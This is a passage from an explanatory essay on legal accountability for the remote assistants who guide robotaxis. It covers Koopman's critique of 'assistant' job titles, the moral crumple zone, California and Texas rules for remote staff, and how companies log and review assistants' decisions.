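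**The law may leave nobody accountable.** Koopman reads Oklahoma's law as making the ADS responsible for traffic violations, but a computer cannot pay a fine or lose its licence. He imagines an untrained assistant in Central America who tells a car in Oklahoma that a light is green and a pedestrian is only a shadow. If the car kills the pedestrian, he argues, there would be "literally nobody responsible", even if a driver on board who made the same mistake would have been negligent.

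This third premise is the most open to challenge. The Oklahoma provision concerns traffic violations and does not by itself prevent the victim's family from suing the company. Koopman's argument therefore also depends on the outcome of such a lawsuit.

### Negligence and defective products

Suppose an assistant approves crossing the line to pass the van, although a motorcycle is visible on the screen, and the rider is hurt. If a driver on board had pulled out, the rider could sue for negligence and would have to show that a careful driver would have waited. If the claim succeeded, the driver's employer would usually have to pay.

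If no person was driving, the company can argue that the rider must prove the product was defective. The rider would then probably need expensive experts to examine software that the company controls. Koopman's *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* argues that victims are more likely to lose such cases. In his view, companies call their staff assistants so that human mistakes will be attributed to the machine.

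Koopman, who says he is not a lawyer, goes too far in calling companies immune to negligence claims. An injured person can sue a company for its own negligence, such as training its staff badly. A court could also decide that a remote assistant owed the rider a duty of care, whatever the job title. The law is therefore uncertain, which helps the companies because an injured rider has to pay to have a court settle the question.

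Koopman's thought experiment is meant to show that the job title should not matter. It concerns a vehicle on a fixed route that only has to stop and go at traffic lights:

1. A driver on board misreads a red light, presses the accelerator and hits someone. The driver is responsible.
2. The driver moves to a control room with a video feed and realistic controls.
3. The company replaces the pedals with two buttons, "stop" and "go".
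4. Software begins to obey the lights by itself, while the person watches and corrects its mistakes.
5. When the software is unsure, it stops the vehicle and displays the question "Is this light green or red?"
6. The software becomes so reliable that nobody watches any more. People in a call centre connect only to answer the question.
7. Investigators find that the buttons feed a machine learning model, which almost always moves the vehicle when someone presses "go".
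8. The company renames its remote operators "remote assistants" and changes nothing else.

Koopman thinks there is no step at which the person stopped being responsible for running a red light. He would impose a duty of care on anyone whose advice has a "high probability of changing vehicle behavior in a way relevant to safety".

Responsibility shrinks at step 6, because someone who no longer watches cannot be blamed for failing to notice trouble. But the person still gives the answer, and should be as careful with it as before. Step 7 is less realistic, because a real robotaxi can check some answers before acting on them. The company can fairly say that the ADS shares control in those cases, but not when the ADS cannot check the answer.

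Koopman also does not need to prove that assistants are drivers. A road worker who waves a car into the path of a truck is not driving but is still careless. Companies could therefore keep the word "assistant" and accept that assistants have some responsibility for safety.

Koopman expects the problem to grow as fleets grow. If an assistant's mistakes have no legal consequences for the company, competition will favour the cheapest staff and the least training. He thinks companies will eventually give the work to chatbots. None of the seven letters describes anything like that, and most of the companies report extensive screening and training. But that screening and training is largely voluntary, so a competitor could do less.

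### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. This person is typically the nearest human and had little control over what happened.

After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. The driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and deserved some of the blame. But Uber had designed the software that failed to brake, and had given one person the tedious job of watching it.

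Remote assistants could fill this role even more easily. The software selects the question, the picture arrives late, and the company times the agent's response. Afterwards, the record shows that a particular person gave the wrong answer. In Austin, the agent's "No" is easy to see, while many people share the decisions that led to a badly worded question and to software that relied on the reply.

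Koopman warns both that nobody will be accountable and that the wrong person will be. These warnings are compatible because the second could come true if the law changed to address the first. At present, a company can say that its assistants have no responsibility for safety. If a legislature responded by making assistants personally liable, the company could blame them instead.

### Three ways to assign responsibility

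Koopman would prefer the law to hold a computer driver to the same duty of care as a human driver and make its manufacturer liable for any negligence. The manufacturer would also be at fault if the ADS accepted bad advice. The injured motorcyclist would not have to find out who had approved the manoeuvre, or in which country.

It can be hard to decide which company is the manufacturer when different companies build the car, write the software, run the fleet and employ the assistants. Koopman accepts that the term needs a careful definition, and wants liability to extend beyond contractors. A more serious objection is that liability may discourage discretion, because a company that pays for every bad decision to cross a line, but not for the queue behind a waiting car, has good reason to forbid its assistants to cross lines at all. A state could reduce this bias by also penalising companies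 whose vehicles block the road.

Another remedy is to give remote assistants legal duties of their own, so that each has a personal reason to look carefully. They would need a licence, monitoring, enough information and enough control over the vehicle. Koopman strongly advises against relying on this remedy, because it invites companies to use assistants as moral crumple zones, people who take the blame for failures they had little control over. The duties would also be hard to enforce against assistants working abroad. It is fair to hold assistants responsible for things they control, such as being sober, looking at the available cameras and refusing to guess, but not for a misleading question or a frozen picture.

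The third remedy is a full handover. Either the computer or a qualified human driver is wholly in charge, and the system must keep the vehicle safe while control passes between them. It would then always be clear who is responsible. But a handover is excessive when the only uncertainty is whether an object is a plastic bag. It also replaces remote assistance with remote driving, which depends much more on the connection, so it could make passing the van less safe.

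Koopman concedes that remote driving will often not be feasible. In those cases he wants a safety driver in the vehicle, which would restore on-site judgement but remove most of the savings from automation.

His detailed recommendations combine parts of all three remedies. The manufacturer would be primarily responsible unless a remote driver had full control through a steering wheel and pedals. Remote staff would still be legally accountable if they were negligent or reckless. States would require them to hold a licence for the type of vehicle, work in a specified place such as the same state, and pass regular skill tests. Companies would keep logs showing who took part in each interaction.

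This division is sensible as long as courts do not treat every wrong answer as negligence. Unlike an individual assistant, the employer can insure against ordinary mistakes and redesign the question that caused them.

### California's rules for remote staff

California has adopted several of these ideas. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced new regulations on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the rules for tests on public roads, and its definitions also apply to commercial services.

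California distinguishes remote assistants from remote drivers, much as SAE does, and requires far more of the drivers. Texas regulates the company that runs a commercial service and has few rules for its staff. The table compares the requirements in California's testing rules and the Texas statute.

| Requirement | California: remote assistant | California: remote driver | Texas: remote staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
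| Driving licence | A valid licence | A valid licence, held for three years, and a state permit | None |
| Driving history | None | At most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | None |
| Training | Certification for each type of request | Certification for each type of task | None |
| Power to stop the vehicle | Required | Required | Not mentioned |
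| Who receives a police notice or citation | The manufacturer | Probably the remote driver | The owner or the authorised company |

California does not specify where an assistant's licence must come from. It requires companies to record the jurisdiction that issued it, which suggests that a foreign licence may be enough. Companies must also explain how they decide how many assistants to have available, but the state sets no minimum.

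Assistants in California can do more than advise, since they must be able to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there. During a traffic stop, they must obey the police and may not "cause the vehicle to move" unless an officer directs them to. That wording is hard to reconcile with the claim that only the ADS decides whether a vehicle moves.

The rules also address emergency services' complaints about delays. Since 1 July 2026, companies applying for or renewing permits to test driverless cars have had to certify that their staff will answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. The person who answers must be aware of the vehicle's situation. During the San Francisco power failure, one call to Waymo lasted 53 minutes. A quick answer will help only if the person can also move the vehicle or knows who can.

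For each driverless test programme, the company must give California a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The company must explain what triggers a request to remote staff, how quickly they respond, what they can see, and the average and maximum latency. State regulators can thus obtain some of the information that companies withheld from Markey. The rules do not require companies to report the share of human answers that change a vehicle's plan.

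Since 1 July, the police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance if a vehicle appears to break a traffic law while driving itself, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Inside Global Tech. This is close to the remedy Koopman prefers, because the notice goes to the manufacturer even if an assistant approved the manoeuvre. Unlike a German technical supervisor, however, an assistant has no power under the testing rules to authorise a breach, such as illegally crossing the line to pass the van.

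### Texas and other states

Texas's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, makes the ADS the "operator" of a vehicle whenever the system is engaged. Unlike the Oklahoma law that Koopman criticises, it also specifies who receives a citation, either the vehicle's owner or, in an authorised commercial service, the company that holds the authorisation. Nobody needs a licence while the system is driving.

Since 28 May 2026, Texas has required companies to have an authorisation to run driverless commercial services, according to San Saba News' *Texas begins enforcement of commercial automated vehicle requirements*. The state also invited the public to report serious safety concerns, according to Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

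Remote staff appear in the statute only as a "fleet support specialist". Each company must give the state a plan with instructions for emergency services on how to reach this person while a vehicle is operating. The statute sets no requirements for the specialist's knowledge, work location or response time. It also prohibits cities from regulating the operation of automated vehicles, so Austin cannot fill these gaps itself.

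The Texas statute doesn't settle who the operator is when someone drives a Tesla remotely. It defines a "human driver" as a person in the vehicle, which excludes someone steering it from a control room. If the automated driving system is no longer engaged, it isn't the operator either. Ordinary traffic law would presumably treat the remote person as the driver. The guidance for police adds to the confusion, because Texas DMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* describes the operator as whoever "causes the Automated Driving System to engage", whereas under the statute the operator is the system itself.

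Under an unusual provision in Texas, the state's Public Safety Commission may exempt automated vehicles from a particular traffic law if this will not cause a risk to public safety. The commission could in principle let them cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle. Because the exemption would apply to every automated vehicle in the same circumstances, nobody would need to judge whether the rule served a purpose on a given street, though a person or the automated system would still have to judge whether the stationary vehicle had broken down and the road was clear.

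Texas can suspend a company's authorisation if a vehicle is unsafe and endangers the public, which the statute defines as causing, or being likely to cause, serious injury. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance might meet this test, but one that waits behind a van for 20 minutes would not. Companies therefore have a stronger reason to avoid a dangerous manoeuvre than a needless wait, which is reasonable, but they face almost no consequences for long waits.

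Some other states are adopting laws that require a driver on board, according to *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, an opinion piece from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The institute objects that such laws defeat the purpose of the technology. They do prevent labour savings, but a driver on board would supply the judgement that remote staff cannot.

### Federal rules

In March 2026, Senator Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. He asked NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, to investigate the practice and said he was working on legislation to regulate it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

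Zoox told Markey that it operates under an NHTSA exemption that expressly allows remote guidance and comes with training and reporting requirements. NHTSA could attach similar conditions to other exemptions, but a company whose vehicles meet federal standards does not need one.

The Federal Highway Administration is sponsoring a study of how to regulate remote assistance and remote driving. TRB's *Regulatory Assessment for Remote Assistance and Remote Driving* lists a budget of about $268,000 and an expected completion date of February 2027. Ohio's transport department manages the study.

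A federal performance standard could avoid the argument about job titles by applying equally to "assistants", "tacticians" and "operators". It might limit how long an emergency official waits for an answer, or how often vehicles act on wrong answers. To address discretion, it would also have to include a count of needless waits.

*Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here* (March 2026), a guide from NACTO, an association of city transport officials, warned that proposed federal legislation could take more authority away from states and cities. National rules would spare companies from having to meet different requirements in different places. But if Congress overrode California's rules before federal standards existed, remote staff could face fewer requirements than they do now.

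### Defined, logged and revocable powers

In November 2026 the writer Gleb Tsipursky proposed in Streetsblog, a news site about transport, that remote helpers have defined, logged and revocable powers. For the van, a defined power might let a trained assistant approve crossing a solid line if the obstruction is stationary, the cameras show enough clear road and no emergency vehicle is approaching. The company would record each use and could withdraw the power from an assistant who used it badly.

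Companies already do part of this. Waymo's agents can use only the tools they have passed a test for, and a separate system they cannot alter enforces the limits. California requires certification for each type of request. The public generally cannot see which rules an assistant may set aside, or under what conditions. Publishing those powers would let people object to them before a crash, and would protect an assistant who stayed within them.

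All seven companies told Markey that they log remote interactions. They differ in what they do about mistakes.

| Company | What it records or reviews | What follows a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora | Each session, linked to the specialist's user identity | A search for the cause, which may lead to new tools or procedures |
| May Mobility | Every proposal, with screen recordings of whole shifts | A simulation of the event and individual counselling; dismissal for severe or persistent errors |
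| Tesla | All remote actions, with weekly audits of selected sessions | Temporary removal from duty for coaching, if an audit finds a gap in knowledge |
| Waymo | Every interaction, with regular audits | Instant decertification, then retraining before the agent returns |

Assistants are therefore already accountable to their employers, even where the company denies they have any responsibility for safety. Logs can make assistants more careful, because knowing that somebody may review a decision gives them a reason to check the rear camera first. Logs can also protect them by recording that the picture was frozen or that the software offered no suitable answer.

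But logging can discourage justified breaches if reviewers punish bad approvals and ignore needless waits. Let *q* be the chance that a reviewer later decides the vehicle should have waited. A mistaken approval costs the assistant a penalty *A*, and a needless wait costs *W*. Approving is the better choice for the assistant only if

*q* × *A* < (1 − *q*) × *W*, or *q* < *W* / (*A* + *W*).

If a mistaken approval is penalised 20 times as heavily as a needless wait, the assistant should approve only when *q* is below about 5%. If a needless wait carries no penalty, the assistant should never approve a manoeuvre that a reviewer might question. A mistaken approval should carry the heavier penalty, because a head-on collision is much worse than a queue. But a needless wait should still carry some penalty, and a larger one if an ambulance is in the queue.

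Waymo's instant decertification makes sense after an agent misses a school bus's stop arms, since the same agent might repeat the mistake an hour later. If Waymo also decertified agents over debatable decisions, they would probably learn to wait. Waymo also measures handling time, which may push agents to hurry. Neither pressure encourages an agent to spend another ten seconds looking for the ambulance. Aurora's approach is more promising for discretion, because the company can respond to an error by changing the tool instead of only correcting the person.

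Reviewers should also judge a decision by what the assistant could see at the time. Bad luck increased blame in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, and a manager who knows that a motorcycle appeared will find it hard to imagine the screen without it. One remedy is to show reviewers the recording only up to the moment of the decision and include a random sample of refusals and long waits.

To show whether a remote assistant judged badly, a log would need to include the images, the question, the permitted answers, the delay and any reason the assistant gave, as well as the final answer. A log of only the assistant's name and answer would make it easy to blame them without knowing whether their judgement was poor. May Mobility records its remote agents' screens but does not keep the raw data it streams to them after a session ends.

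Access to records also matters. German authorities can demand records of a supervisor's decisions, but Waymo and May Mobility told a senator that similar information was confidential. If only the employer can read the log, the employer can discipline an assistant for crossing the line, but the people waiting behind the van cannot find out whether anyone decided to keep the car there.
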